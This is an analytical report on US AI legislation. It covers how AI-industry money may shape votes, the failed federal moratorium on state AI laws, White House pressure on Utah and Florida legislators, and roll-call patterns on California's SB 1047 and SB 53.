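In a hypothetical chamber of 100 members, 50 have always opposed AI audits and 50 have always supported them. An industry group gives money to 40 of the opponents and 10 of the supporters, and nobody changes their mind. When the chamber votes on audits, 80 percent of the members who received money vote against them, compared with 20 percent of those who didn't, a 60-point gap even though the money had no effect.

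Kalla and Broockman explain that the error can also make money look less effective than it is. Suppose the group gives only to ten supporters of audits who might waver, and five of them switch. Half of the recipients now vote with the group, compared with all 50 of its reliable allies, who received nothing. The money therefore appears useless, although it won five votes.

Stephen Ansolabehere, John de Figueiredo and James Snyder reviewed about 40 studies of contributions and congressional votes in *Why Is There So Little Money in U.S. Politics?* (2003). In about three-quarters of the cases, contributions had no statistically significant effect or the opposite of the expected effect. In their own analysis of the scores that the US Chamber of Commerce gives members for their votes, the apparent effect of money almost vanished once they accounted for party, constituency and each member's lasting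 views. They concluded that most contributors give because they enjoy taking part in politics, much as people give to charity.

Kalla and Broockman accept that null results outnumber positive ones in this research but doubt that they prove much, because most of the studies can't rule out either kind of reverse causation. Thomas Stratmann pooled studies from the same literature in 2005 and found that contributions did affect votes, which is possible if many of the individual studies were too small to detect a modest effect.

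*Quid Pro Quo?* (2020), by Anthony Fowler, Haritz Garro and Jörg Spenkuch, uses share prices instead of roll calls. They reasoned that if a friendly legislator does valuable favours for a company, investors should notice. They studied very close elections in which a company's PAC had backed one side. Whether a candidate gets 50.1 or 49.9 percent is largely luck, so companies whose candidates barely won should otherwise resemble those whose candidates barely lost. If a candidate's win brings the company favours, share prices should rise for the winners' backers relative to the losers' backers.

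They found no such difference in elections for Congress, governor or state legislatures. A second test, which tracked share prices as the expected winners of Senate races changed during the campaign, had the same result. Together the tests ruled out an average gain of more than about 0.3 percent of a company's value.

That is good evidence that PAC contributions don't usually bring companies very large gains, but smaller gains remain possible. For a company worth $100 billion, 0.3 percent is $300 million, while a PAC can give a candidate only $10,000 over a primary and general election. The study would also miss any benefit the company could get whichever candidate won. If both candidates already feared its money, for example, investors would have no reason to revalue its shares when one of them won. Super PACs can also spend hundreds of times more on one race than the contributions in this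 study.

### What would isolate an effect on AI votes

So far, the candidates backed by the AI networks have only made statements, and these differ. NDTV Profit reports that Representative Jimmy Panetta of California, whom Leading the Future's Democratic arm supported with nearly $600,000, stressed "preserving American innovation and competitiveness". That is close to the network's position, but he may have held this view before it supported him. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of the network's top beneficiaries, called for federal guardrails. Byron Donalds, whom the network helped with more than $2 million in ads, won the Florida governorship and endorsed state AI rules that its funders oppose.

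A researcher would first need to know what position each candidate held before any money arrived. Both networks' candidate questionnaires are a good source for this. If the networks published the answers, anyone could match supported members with unsupported ones who had given the same answers, then compare their votes from January 2027 onwards.

The votes studied would also have to divide legislators, unlike the Senate's 99–1 vote on state AI laws. Committee and amendment votes on a single provision, such as audits or liability, would be more informative.

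Even then, the sample would be small, because the two networks together backed about 50 winners. If a researcher compared 50 supported members with 50 similar unsupported ones on one vote, chance alone could produce a gap of nearly 20 percentage points. The study would need many votes over several years to detect anything but a very large effect.

Matching can't account for what a network knew about a candidate but the researcher doesn't. A better approach would be to study money that was given or withdrawn for reasons unrelated to the legislators. Greg Brockman's cancelled $25 million gift might qualify, because he withdrew it after OpenAI employees objected. If Leading the Future had already listed the candidates it planned to support with that money, researchers could compare them with the candidates it did support. Only Leading the Future could say whether such a list exists.

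Advertising is easier to study. A network could choose at random where to air its ads in its next round of primaries and compare the results with those in similar places it left out. This would measure selection, the effect on who wins, but not discipline, the effect on how legislators vote. Legislators may already be voting with a network's money in mind even if they have never received a dollar from it or faced one of its ads. Kalla and Broockman compare studies that count only the money spent to police who judge the role of guns in robbery by counting only the shots fired.

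## How party leaders and the White House enforce a line on state AI laws

Party leaders can pressure legislators by deciding what reaches a vote and what else goes into the same bill, and presidents can have the executive branch withhold grants or go to court. Since May 2025, Republican leaders and the Trump administration have used most of these powers to try to stop states from regulating AI. By December 2026 they had not got a preemption law through Congress, although bills they disliked had stalled in two Republican states.

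### A ten-year freeze inside a budget bill

In May 2025, House Republicans added a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws to the "One Big Beautiful Bill", which carried most of President Trump's tax and immigration agenda. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a conservative-leaning think tank, had proposed the idea a year earlier. Bracy reports in *Proposed federal moratorium on US state-level AI regulation passes House committee* that the House Energy and Commerce Committee approved the moratorium 29 to 24 after Democrats tried to remove it.

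Attaching the moratorium to the budget bill was attractive because any Republican who wanted the tax cuts had to accept the moratorium too. The bill could therefore carry technology measures that are usually hard to pass on their own (Axios, 2025). It was also a reconciliation bill, a type of budget bill that the Senate can pass by a simple majority instead of the 60 votes most other bills need.

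The House passed the whole package by 215 to 214 (Hendrix and Lima-Strong, 2025, *US House Passes 10-Year Moratorium on State AI Laws*). A vote for it is very weak evidence of a member's views on AI. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican, voted yes but later said she hadn't known the moratorium was there, and wrote on X that she would otherwise have voted no. Her leaders had put the provision where she didn't notice it, without persuading or disciplining her on AI. Mike Flood of Nebraska also admitted that he hadn't known about a clause on judges' powers, according to a press article that the Office of Rep. Lieu republished.

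Greene then promised to oppose the bill when it came back from the Senate. If every other member had voted as before, her switch alone would have defeated it. Caldwell (2025) reported in *Speaker Johnson, Marjorie Taylor Greene at Loggerheads on Artificial Intelligence Regulation* that Speaker Mike Johnson, who considered the moratorium vital for national security, suggested it would stay in the bill anyway.

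### The bargaining in the Senate

Under the Senate's Byrd Rule, everything in a reconciliation bill must relate directly to the budget, and a plain ban on state AI laws does not. Ted Cruz of Texas, who chaired the Commerce Committee, used his control of the committee's text to turn the ban into a funding condition. States could draw on a new $500 million fund for AI infrastructure only if they gave up regulating AI for ten years, according to The Texas Tribune (2025).

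Maria Cantwell of Washington, the committee's senior Democrat, argued that a loophole also put all $42 billion of federal broadband money at risk. Cruz called the programme optional and said in the Senate Commerce Committee's *ICYMI* that the Senate's parliamentarian, who advises on its rules, had settled the budget question in his favour. Whether Cantwell was right about the loophole mattered a great deal to the states. Divided equally among the fifty, $500 million is $10 million each, which a large state could easily give up to keep its laws, but $42 billion is $840 million each.

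Four of the 53 Republican senators objected loudly: Rand Paul of Kentucky, Ron Johnson of Wisconsin, Josh Hawley of Missouri and Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee. With all 47 Democrats, they would have 51 votes, just enough to delete the provision. Blackburn explained her objections in a letter to the Republican leader, John Thune, and Hawley signed it.

House and Senate leaders and the White House all backed the moratorium at first, according to Associated Press' *How a GOP Rift Over Tech Regulation Doomed a Ban* (2025). It was also the top priority of companies including Microsoft and Meta, Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump's Tax Bill* (2025) reports. But the opponents included 17 Republican governors and 40 state attorneys general, according to Inside Privacy. By his own account, the conservative activist Mike Davis texted Trump and advised him to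 stay neutral, against what he described as heavy pressure from the White House adviser David Sacks, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and Cruz.

On the last weekend of June, Cruz offered Blackburn a compromise. The freeze would last five years and exempt some laws, including Tennessee's ELVIS Act, which restricts AI imitations of musicians' voices, and laws on children's online safety. Cruz told the Senate that Trump had called the deal "a terrific agreement".

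Blackburn abandoned it within a day. *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states* (Brown and O'Brien, 2025) reports that critics had found a clause under which a state might be unable to enforce even an exempted law if it placed an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems. About 140 advocacy groups warned that companies could use such vague wording to challenge nearly any state law. Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon said he had called her too, according to *Senators Reject 10-Year Ban on State-Level AI Regulation* (Perrigo and Chow, 2025).

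Blackburn said the text would not protect the people who most needed it. The legal argument may have persuaded her, or she may have worried about angering conservative activists. She faced both at about the same time, so her reason can't be inferred from her change of mind. The president's reported approval did not stop her from joining Cantwell in an amendment to delete the whole provision.

### Why 99 senators voted the same way

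The Senate voted 99 to 1 to adopt that amendment after 4 a.m. on 1 July 2025. Cruz voted to delete his own provision. Thom Tillis of North Carolina cast the only vote to keep it, and a person with knowledge of the matter told Perrigo and Chow that his vote may have been a mistake.

Republicans who liked the moratorium had little reason to vote for it by then. Once 51 senators were ready to remove it, voting to keep it could not save it, but could anger a governor or be used in an opponent's advertisement. The result is therefore consistent with anywhere from 51 to 98 senators truly wanting the provision gone. The upper limit is 98 because Cruz voted to remove it but plainly wanted to keep it.

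Republican leaders also had a larger bill to pass. They could lose three of their 53 senators and still win with the vice president's tie-breaking vote. The Washington Times (2025) noted that Paul and Tillis had already said they would vote against the package, which left room for only one more defection. According to the Daily Caller News Foundation, some conservatives were uneasy about voting for a bill containing the moratorium. Deleting it removed that problem. Putting a provision in a must-pass bill helps leaders get it through as long as dissenters are unwilling to sink the whole bill. When the margin is this thin, two or three senators who might sink it can make leaders drop the provision.

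The 99 senators also wanted different things to happen next. *Senate votes 99-1 to remove AI moratorium from megabill* (Gross, 2025) reports that Cantwell hoped for a national framework that would help the industry and protect consumers. In a statement printed in full in *US Senate Drops Proposed Moratorium on State AI Laws in Budget Vote* (Hendrix, 2025), Blackburn asked Congress to pass "federally preemptive legislation" on children's safety and privacy before blocking the states. She objected to overriding state laws without replacing them, but not to preemption itself. John Cornyn of Texas worried about what would happen to his state's new AI law but was also reluctant to impose federal rules.

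A vote on the five-year compromise would have revealed much more, and many senators were probably glad to avoid it. *Ted Cruz plan to punish states that regulate AI shot down* quotes Cruz saying many colleagues "would prefer not to vote on this matter". He claimed the compromise would have "passed easily" if Blackburn had stuck with it. He had an interest in saying so, but Jim Steyer of Common Sense Media, a children's group that opposed the moratorium, also said the moratorium had looked hours earlier as though it might survive.

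### The defence bill and the executive order

*GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025) reports that Republicans were circulating preemption language again by November 2025. This time they tried to attach it to the annual defence bill, which Congress treats as a bill it has to pass. The first bill's main advantage was that reconciliation rules protected it from a filibuster in the Senate, whereas the defence bill needed 60 votes to overcome one. Even if all 53 Republicans had agreed, they would have needed seven Democrats. The attempt failed in December.

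Trump then turned to powers that don't require a vote in Congress. In Executive Order 14365, signed on 11 December, he told the attorney general to set up an AI Litigation Task Force with the "sole responsibility" of challenging state AI laws. The order also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). That money is what remains of a state's broadband grant after the state has paid for new connections. Cruz had proposed a similar funding condition in the summer, but the Senate deleted it.

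An executive order cannot repeal a state law. Alan Butler, who leads the privacy group EPIC, makes this point about each of the administration's moves, and its lawsuits can override a state law only if a judge agrees with them. The order can still discourage legislators in the meantime, because a state senator considering an AI bill has to guess whether the administration will call it onerous, how much money her state would lose and what a lawsuit would cost to defend.

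The Justice Department and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, both sued over Colorado's 2024 law on algorithmic discrimination. The lawsuits may have strengthened the case for weakening it, but the state was likely to change it anyway. Governor Jared Polis had been trying to get the law reworked since before the order existed, and the state had delayed enforcement only until June 2026. Before any court had ruled, the legislature replaced the law with a weaker one based on notices to the public, and Polis signed it on 14 May 2026.

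The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection law, has tried a third route. In July 2026 its commissioners voted 2 to 0 to seek comments on a policy statement under which federal law would implicitly override state laws like Colorado's where the two conflict. EPIC replied that the FTC has no authority to preempt state law. The statement was still a proposal at the end of November.

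### The White House and Utah

The administration has also put direct pressure on Republican state legislators. In February 2026, Axios reported that the White House was pressing Utah's Doug Fiefia to abandon HB 286, his frontier AI bill. *Utah's AI bill is everything David Sacks asked for*, a modelrepublic newsletter that criticised the campaign against the bill, says officials spoke to him several times and told him no changes would help.

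The White House Office of Intergovernmental Affairs called the bill "unfixable" in a one-sentence letter, *Opposition to Utah HB 286* (2026). Officials gave no reasons, asked for no amendments and made no explicit threat, although Utah's legislators could have connected the letter with the funding conditions Trump had ordered two months earlier.

The bill probably died in the Utah House. Majority Leader Casey Snider moved to "circle" it there, which sets a bill aside, and it never received a final vote, Utah Public Radio (2026) reports. News From The States also reports that it was circled on the House floor. Broadband Breakfast reports that it died in the Senate, but the local coverage of the session is more detailed.

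Snider's motion is an example of agenda control, which is central to Cox and McCubbins's theory of parties. It spared his colleagues a roll-call vote in which they would have had to side with either the White House or a popular child-safety measure. Without that vote, there is no way to count how many of them had changed their minds.

The sequence of events is strong evidence that the memo mattered. Melissa McKay of the Child First Policy Center, which supported the bill, told Axios that the memo had created "enough confusion and conflicting opinions to doom it". House Speaker Mike Schultz said that he understood the administration's concerns and that legislators would keep studying the bill. The memo contained no argument, so party discipline is a likelier explanation than persuasion on the merits, though White House officials may have made arguments in private.

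Some Utah Republicans could have doubted HB 286 without being pressured. The memo's recipient, Senate Majority Leader Kirk Cullimore, had sponsored much of the state's AI legislation and had signed Fiefia's 2025 letter about the federal moratorium. At the time, he told Deseret News (2025) that the moratorium was meant to prevent "foundational regulations", which restrict the kind of technology companies can develop, and that Utah's laws contained none. HB 286 regulated developers, so he could have opposed it without contradicting himself. Bills on deepfakes and companion chatbots, which mostly concern how people use AI, advanced in the same session.

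Other Republicans openly defied the White House. KUER's *Trump is pressuring Utah on an AI bill* (2026) reports that Governor Spencer Cox criticised the White House's interference and said states should lead on AI policy. The law firm Mintz (2026) reports that a group of Republican state legislators wrote a joint letter objecting to officials who were "seeking to pressure lawmakers in Utah and other states".

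Fiefia beat Dan McCay by 39 points in their June primary for a state Senate seat. Endorsing McCay would have been the obvious way for the administration to punish Fiefia, but Broadband Breakfast's account of the race mentions no such effort. The administration's opposition hurt Fiefia's bill without hurting his career. That may reassure future sponsors, though a majority leader can still set their bills aside.

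### Florida's Speaker against its governor

In Florida, Governor Ron DeSantis supported an "AI Bill of Rights" that passed the state Senate in early March 2026. House Speaker Daniel Perez told reporters that he would not take it up and that he shared the White House's view of state AI laws, according to Axios' *White House puts red state AI laws under scrutiny* (2026).

Perez may have agreed with the president. Axios does not describe a threat against him, and a leader who shares the White House's position doesn't need to be threatened. The White House needs only one well-placed ally to block a bill in a state legislature. Some of the members Perez leads might have voted for the bill, but his decision stopped them whether or not they agreed with him.

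DeSantis had no comparable power, because a governor can't make a Speaker hold a vote on a bill.

### Governors' veto threats

Veto power is still considerable, and Democratic governors have used it to influence AI bills too. Suppose a legislature's majority values a strict bill at 10, a weaker one at 6 and no bill at 0. The governor will sign the weaker bill and says she will veto the strict one. If q is the probability that she is bluffing, passing the strict bill is worth 10 × q on average. The majority will insist on it over the weaker bill only if it thinks q is above 0.6.

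Most legislators would therefore vote for the weaker bill, even though they preferred the strict one. Anyone who looked only at the roll call would think they wanted the weaker bill, when they were voting for what the governor would accept. The legislature could override her veto, but in most states that takes a larger majority than passing the bill does.

A governor can threaten a veto without raising any money, and her threat is more believable than a donor's threat to spend because legislators know she can carry it out with a signature. Vetoing a bill makes her later threats more credible. Gavin Newsom's 2024 veto gave California's legislators good reason to find out what he would accept before they tried again, though his group of experts may also have persuaded some of them. Kathy Hochul had the same power when she got New York's legislators to weaken the RAISE Act.

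Lobbyists can ask a governor to veto a bill, but they can't rely on getting a veto. Connecticut's governor, for example, signed a bill that the trade group CCIA wanted him to veto.

### How preemption shrank

In a framework published in March 2026, the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". Republicans still lacked the votes to pass one alone, and they narrowed the proposed preemption of state laws as they looked for Democratic support.

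On 4 June, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a bipartisan draft called the Great American AI Act. It combined a three-year freeze on state laws about AI development with measures that might attract votes, including a long extension of a 2015 law on sharing information about cyberattacks, according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026). In return for the freeze, OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind would face audits twice a year.

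Although Trahan co-wrote the draft, her fellow House Democrats rejected it within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group complained the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Twelve days later, 203 state legislators from 42 states signed a letter against the draft. They predicted that technology companies would "weaponize" the freeze in court to attack state measures outside its intended scope.

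The FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte and Trahan introduced in July, was narrower again. It explicitly left states free to protect minors, set rules for their own purchases of AI and regulate the businesses and people who use it. Trahan narrowed it further after the election:

| Proposal | State laws it would block |
| --- | --- |
| House budget bill, May 2025 | Laws regulating AI, for ten years |
| Cruz–Blackburn compromise, June 2025 | The same for five years, with exceptions such as child safety, in states that take the money |
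| Great American AI Act draft, June 2026 | Laws on AI development, for three years |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | New duties on developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting |
| Trahan's revision, November 2026 | Only laws less protective than the federal one |

The last version would leave the strictest state laws in place, so it would give companies little of the uniformity they asked for. It would also add audits and disclosure for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors. Obernolte had not signed on to this version, and Trahan may go ahead without him, according to a Politico report that Lau and colleagues cite.

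### After the November elections

No federal statute overrides state AI laws in general, and Republicans lose control of both chambers' agendas in January 2027. Democratic leaders can then keep another freeze on state laws from reaching the floor as easily as Johnson brought the first one there. But they can't easily pass a law of their own, because they would need four Republican votes to reach 60 in the Senate, and Trump could veto whatever passes. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, or 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone votes. Democrats will hold 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats, so they would need 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate.

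The president's veto threat therefore matters more than it did when his party controlled Congress. He also keeps the task force, the funding conditions and the FTC proposal, none of which depends on which party controls the House.

His informal influence will reach fewer states. Democrats won full control of six more state governments in November and now hold 30 governorships, Lau and colleagues report. A Democratic majority leader is unlikely to act on a one-sentence memo from a Republican White House, so in those states the administration will have to rely on money and lawsuits.

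Governors of both parties are defending state authority over AI, but the division of powers they propose may not protect state rules on frontier AI. On 22 November, the National Governors Association asked Congress to let the federal government oversee risks of national and international scope and leave states room to govern how AI is used, according to PYMNTS's *Governors Urge Congress to Preserve State Authority in National AI Framework*. A catastrophe caused by a frontier model would be a national risk by almost any definition. At a panel in December, Fiefia similarly said the federal government should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines, Keith reports. He still plans to reintroduce his own bill in Utah's next session, where Republican leaders will again decide whether it gets a vote.

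## What predicts votes on safety and liability bills

Utah's House leaders let their members avoid a recorded vote on frontier AI rules. Legislators in California, New York and Illinois have voted on such rules, and the roll calls give some evidence of who supports them. The statistical research on AI votes is older and mostly covers other subjects, but it shows which explanations researchers can measure.

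### AI votes from 2019 to 2022

In *Investigating the politics and content of US State artificial intelligence legislation*, Parinandi, Crosson and colleagues (2024) started from the National Conference of State Legislatures' list of 181 AI bills from 2018 to August 2022. States enacted only 27 of them. The researchers found 32 roll calls on final passage, held between 2019 and 2022, with over 1,700 individual votes, so more than four-fifths of the bills contributed nothing to the voting data.

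To measure how differently the two parties voted, they used an index named after the political scientist Stuart Rice. A version that fits their description is

U = |(D_yes − D_no) − (R_yes − R_no)| / 2

- D_yes and D_no are the shares of voting Democrats who voted yes and no.
- R_yes and R_no are the same shares for Republicans.

U is 1 if every Democrat votes yes and every Republican votes no, and 0 if both parties divide in the same proportions. The formula printed in the article would give a perfect party-line vote a score of 0 because it has extra absolute-value signs, which are probably a typing error.

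Early AI votes divided the parties very little, but by 2022 the average AI vote divided them more than the average vote on all subjects did. In a regression, which estimates the effect of one factor while holding others constant, the party gap also grew faster on AI than on other subjects. The regression did not clearly show whether AI votes were more partisan over the whole period.

The trend is based on little data. There were 32 roll calls over four years, or about eight a year, so two or three bitter fights could raise an annual average. The 1,700 individual votes add little information about the trend, because everyone who votes on the same bill shares the same value of U. Parinandi and colleagues say they have no strong theory to explain the increase and make no causal claim about it.

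### Party, ideology and the type of bill

The researchers also estimated how likely each legislator was to vote yes. In simplified form, their fullest model is

chance of a yes vote = a + b × conservatism + c × Republican + other factors + state effect + bill effect

- Conservatism is a score from about −3 for the most liberal legislators to 3 for the most conservative.
- Republican is 1 for a Republican and 0 for a Democrat.
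- The other factors include the legislator's chamber, membership of a committee that handled the bill, and the state's income and unemployment rate.
- The state and bill effects allow for some states or bills attracting more yes votes from everyone.

In an analysis of all the bills together, Republicans were about 5 percent less likely to vote yes than Democrats with similar characteristics. The coefficient for conservatism was b = −0.074. If this is read as a change in probability, a legislator who is two points more conservative is about 15 percentage points less likely to vote yes.

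Nearly all of this division came from consumer protection bills. Two coders read each bill and put it in this category if it protected the public against misuse of AI or illegal discrimination, or promoted equal opportunity. A 2022 Colorado bill that required agencies to tell the public how they used facial recognition counted, but a 2020 Utah law that set up AI partnerships between universities and companies did not.

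On consumer-protection bills, the model's predicted chance of a yes vote was 99.8 percent for a Democrat and 84 percent for a Republican. It was about 20 points lower for the most conservative legislators than for the most liberal. On the other bills, neither party nor ideology had a consistent effect.

Parinandi and colleagues suggest, but don't directly test, that Democrats and liberals were already more willing to regulate business and protect civil rights, while almost nobody has a reason to object to a partnership between universities and companies. This explanation fits Jacobson and colleagues' finding that the choice of policy tool can cause partisan conflict. But the second category contains every bill that wasn't classified as consumer protection, including some that had little to do with economic development, so the lack of a pattern there may partly reflect the mix of bills.

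Legislators were also more likely to vote for a consumer-protection bill if they sat on a committee with jurisdiction over it. They may have learned more about the bill, or changed it until they liked it.

The economic results are harder to explain. States were less likely to adopt AI laws when unemployment or inflation was high, yet individual legislators were more likely to vote for them in hard times. Parinandi and colleagues suggest that legislators see AI bills as useful for the economy but put off passing them while voters are worried about jobs.

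A simpler explanation is that the economic measures may reflect something other than the economy. The inflation figure is national, so it has one value a year and could reflect anything that changed across the country that year. Unemployment jumped in 2020, when the pandemic interrupted many legislative sessions. When the researchers adjusted for many legislators voting on the same bill, the economic effects on consumer-protection votes were no longer statistically significant, but the effects of party and ideology were significant.

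### Which states write AI bills

Legislators can vote only on bills that someone introduces. In a Brookings Institution study, *Why AI policy thrives in some states and fades in others*, Denford, Dawson and colleagues (2026) looked at 385 state bills. They used qualitative comparative analysis, which searches for combinations of conditions shared by states with the same outcome, instead of estimating each condition's effect separately.

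A Democratic-leaning electorate combined with a young population led to many AI bills, as did high income combined with a Democratic governor. California, New York, Illinois, Maryland, New Jersey and Washington fit both combinations. A Republican-leaning electorate led to few bills, as did an older population combined with either low income or a Republican governor.

States introduced many AI bills to protect individuals only if they had a Democratic-leaning electorate, high income and high poverty, as in California and New York. Bills on general AI governance were common in high-income states that also had either high poverty or a Democratic governor.

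Denford and colleagues conclude that a state needs both the capacity and the political will to write AI laws. This is plausible, but the study is inconsistent in several places. It gives its period as January 2023 to October 2025 in one place and as the 2025 session in another. It describes low activity as an absence of AI legislation, although every state introduced at least one bill. It also classifies Virginia as having a Republican governor in one result and a Democratic governor in another. The broad contrast between richer Democratic states and poorer Republican ones is more reliable than the exact combinations.

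The contrast is also much weaker for laws than for bills. By July 2026, about 61 percent of states under full Republican control had enacted an AI law that year, compared with 69 percent of those under full Democratic control, according to Brennen. About a third of the AI laws enacted in 2025 had sponsors from both parties, as did almost the same share in 2026. Only 11 percent in 2025 and 7 percent in 2026 had primary sponsors from both parties, so legislators more often added their names to the other party's bill than led one together.

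"Consumer protection" has become a less useful category since Parinandi and colleagues' data ended. Broad laws against algorithmic discrimination have nearly disappeared from state agendas. Republican Iowa and Democratic Washington both restricted health insurers' use of AI in 2026, and Republican Nebraska and Democratic Connecticut both regulated prices that AI adjusts by buyer or time. A 16-point party gap from 2022 may therefore be a poor guide to votes on current consumer bills.

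State rules on frontier AI still come from Democrats. Besides California, New York and Illinois, Brennen mentions only Connecticut, which enacted protections for whistleblowers at frontier developers but did not require risk assessments, incident reports or audits.

### How California's second bill differed from its first

California provides the best comparison because the same senator, Scott Wiener, got two frontier AI bills through the same legislature a year apart. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024 and signed SB 53 exactly a year later.

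| | SB 1047 | SB 53 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Central duty | Take "reasonable care" to prevent severe harm | Publish a safety framework and follow it |
| Models covered | More than $100 million to train, or $10 million to modify | More than 10^26 operations in training |
| Harm in question | Mass casualties, or damage above $500 million | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or damage above $1 billion |
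| Outside audits | Every year from 2026 | Not required |
| Ability to shut a model down fully | Required | Not required |

Fortune (2024) describes the duty of care and damage level in SB 1047, and Andrews's *California awaits fate of legislature-approved AI safety bill* gives the cost thresholds.

The most important difference is in liability. In negligence cases, courts ask whether someone took reasonable care, meaning the precautions a sensible person would have taken. Suppose a developer publishes a plan with weak tests, follows it exactly, and releases a model that then helps someone attack a power grid. Under SB 1047, the Attorney General could have argued that the tests were unreasonably weak. Under SB 53, the weak tests alone would not violate the framework requirement, because the developer followed its plan.

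SB 53 therefore punishes a developer for hiding its plan, misreporting or breaking its own rules. It mostly leaves it to ordinary negligence law, which applied before either bill, to determine whether the precautions were good enough. A company could much more easily predict what it would have to do to comply.

SB 53 allows some private lawsuits. Employees who win a whistleblower case can recover their lawyers' fees, according to the legislature's summary of the bill, reproduced in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025). The law also stops California's cities and counties from making their own rules on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk, so developers got uniform rules within the state, though not across the country.

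### Who voted for the two bills

SB 1047 first passed the Senate 32 to 1 in May 2024, with seven senators not voting, according to LegiScan's *Votes* (2024). In August, the Assembly passed an amended version 48 to 16. SB 53 passed the Senate 37 to 0 in May 2025 and the Assembly 59 to 7 in September. The Senate then approved the Assembly's changes 29 to 8.

Three of the votes on the two bills can be divided by party:

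| Vote | Democrats | Republicans |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SB 1047, Senate Appropriations Committee, May 2024 | 5 yes | 2 not voting |
| SB 53, full Senate, May 2025 | 27 yes, 3 not voting | 10 yes |
| SB 53, full Assembly, September 2025 | 55 yes, 5 not voting | 4 yes, 7 no, 9 not voting |

The committee vote comes from Open States' *Vote on SB 1047* (2024), the Senate names from the California Legislature's analysis, and the Assembly names from the California State Assembly's *Assembly Journal* (2025).

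SB 53 divided the parties in the Assembly, but less than some ordinary legislation did. Among members who voted on it, all of the Democrats and 36 percent of the Republicans voted yes, so U was 0.64. On the same day, the Assembly passed another Wiener bill, on transportation, by 46 to 20 with every Republican against it, so U was 1.

The index excludes the nine Republicans who didn't vote. A California bill needs the votes of a majority of all members, or 41 in the Assembly, so not voting has the same effect as voting no. Ninety-two percent of all Assembly Democrats voted for SB 53, compared with 20 percent of all Republicans. Some of the members who didn't vote may have been out of the room, while others may have opposed the bill without wanting to say so.

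At least five California state senators switched from yes to no between the Senate's two votes on the bill, though it passed easily both times. In May, 37 of the 40 senators voted yes and the other three did not vote. The final vote in September was 29 to 8, according to the California State Senate's *Senate Daily Summary* (2025). The summary doesn't name the eight who voted no, but they were probably all Republicans, since every no vote in the Assembly came from a Republican.

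Two Republican senators, Brian Jones and Kelly Seyarto, changed in the other direction for a while. Neither voted on SB 1047 in committee in 2024, but both voted for SB 53, a very different bill, in May 2025.

The Assembly's early and final counts also differ, probably because members can add their votes afterwards as long as the outcome stays the same. Fortune reported that SB 1047 had passed by 41 to 9, but the final count was 48 to 16. The law firm Fisher Phillips reported 45 to 7 for SB 53, but the final count was 59 to 7.

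If no legislator switched sides, the late voters split 7 to 7 on SB 1047 and 14 to 0 on SB 53. Their votes could no longer affect the result and only put their positions on the record. Almost half of the late votes on SB 1047 could have come from one party, but the difference between the bills still suggests that critics of SB 1047 were much keener to be seen opposing it than critics of SB 53 were.

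### What the final votes leave out

When the Senate passed SB 53 unanimously in May 2025, the bill mainly protected whistleblowers and proposed CalCompute, a public computing cluster. It did not yet regulate how developers manage catastrophic risk. In July, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) still described the bill's subject as "CalCompute: foundation models: whistleblowers". Republicans who voted yes in May and no in September may therefore not have changed their views.

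Protecting employees who report dangers seems to attract more support than telling companies how to prevent them. Connecticut enacted only the whistleblower provision, which is consistent with this.

Wiener added the safety duties in the Assembly in July, including independent annual audits from 2030. The bill's path from there appears in Open States' *SB 53* (2025):

| Date in 2025 | Vote | The bill at that point |
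| --- | --- | --- |
| 16 July | Privacy committee, 9–0 | Audits from 2030 |
| 29 August | Appropriations committee, 11–1 | Committee amends the bill; audits gone from the next version |
| 11 September | Privacy committee, 12–1 | No audits, further changes |
| 12 September | Full Assembly, 59–7 | Same text |
| 13 September | Full Senate, 29–8 | Same text |

The Appropriations Committee had put the bill on its suspense file, where California legislators hold costly bills and then decide many of them together with little debate. CalMatters' comparison of the bill's versions shows that the next one removed the audit duty. The bill's history lists no separate floor vote on the removal, so no roll call shows which members of the full Assembly wanted audits.

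The privacy committee recorded three more yes votes after the audits were removed from the bill. Some members may have found the weaker bill easier to support, but others may have missed the July meeting.

More changes followed on 5 September. Instead of describing their testing procedures "in specific detail", developers now needed a framework that describes how they approach testing and industry standards. The Attorney General lost the power to update the definition of covered models, and incident reports went to the Office of Emergency Services instead. Other changes made the bill stricter by requiring large developers to send the state summaries of catastrophic risks from using models internally, and by extending some duties to smaller frontier developers.

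A final vote can hide disagreement over what a bill should require. Suppose 40 of a chamber's 100 members want audits, 50 would accept only a reporting duty, and 10 want no law at all. An audit amendment would fail 60 to 40. If a committee removes the audits first, the bill passes 90 to 10, and the 40 members who wanted audits vote the same way as the 50 who opposed them.

New York's roll calls on the RAISE Act are hard to interpret because legislators voted for the bill before Governor Kathy Hochul got them to weaken it. Those who voted yes may have supported the stricter text or expected her to soften it.

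Illinois is the best place to look for support for audits because its legislature kept them in a bill that became law. Even there, a vote on the whole bill doesn't separate support for audits from support for its other provisions.

### Bills that would widen or limit liability

There is little voting evidence on most of the bills that deal most directly with lawsuits, so their sponsors are a better guide than roll calls. Republicans in Congress have led efforts both to expand developers' liability and to limit it. Josh Hawley co-wrote the AI LEAD Act, which would let injured people sue developers. Cynthia Lummis of Wyoming introduced the Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act in June 2025. It would protect developers from some lawsuits when doctors, lawyers or other professionals use their models, if the developers publish certain technical information.

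California Democrats have also proposed different approaches to AI liability. Senator Jerry McNerney's SB 813, introduced in 2025, would have let private bodies certify AI models and given certified developers a defence in some injury cases. Wiener's SB 1047 would instead have created a new duty of care.

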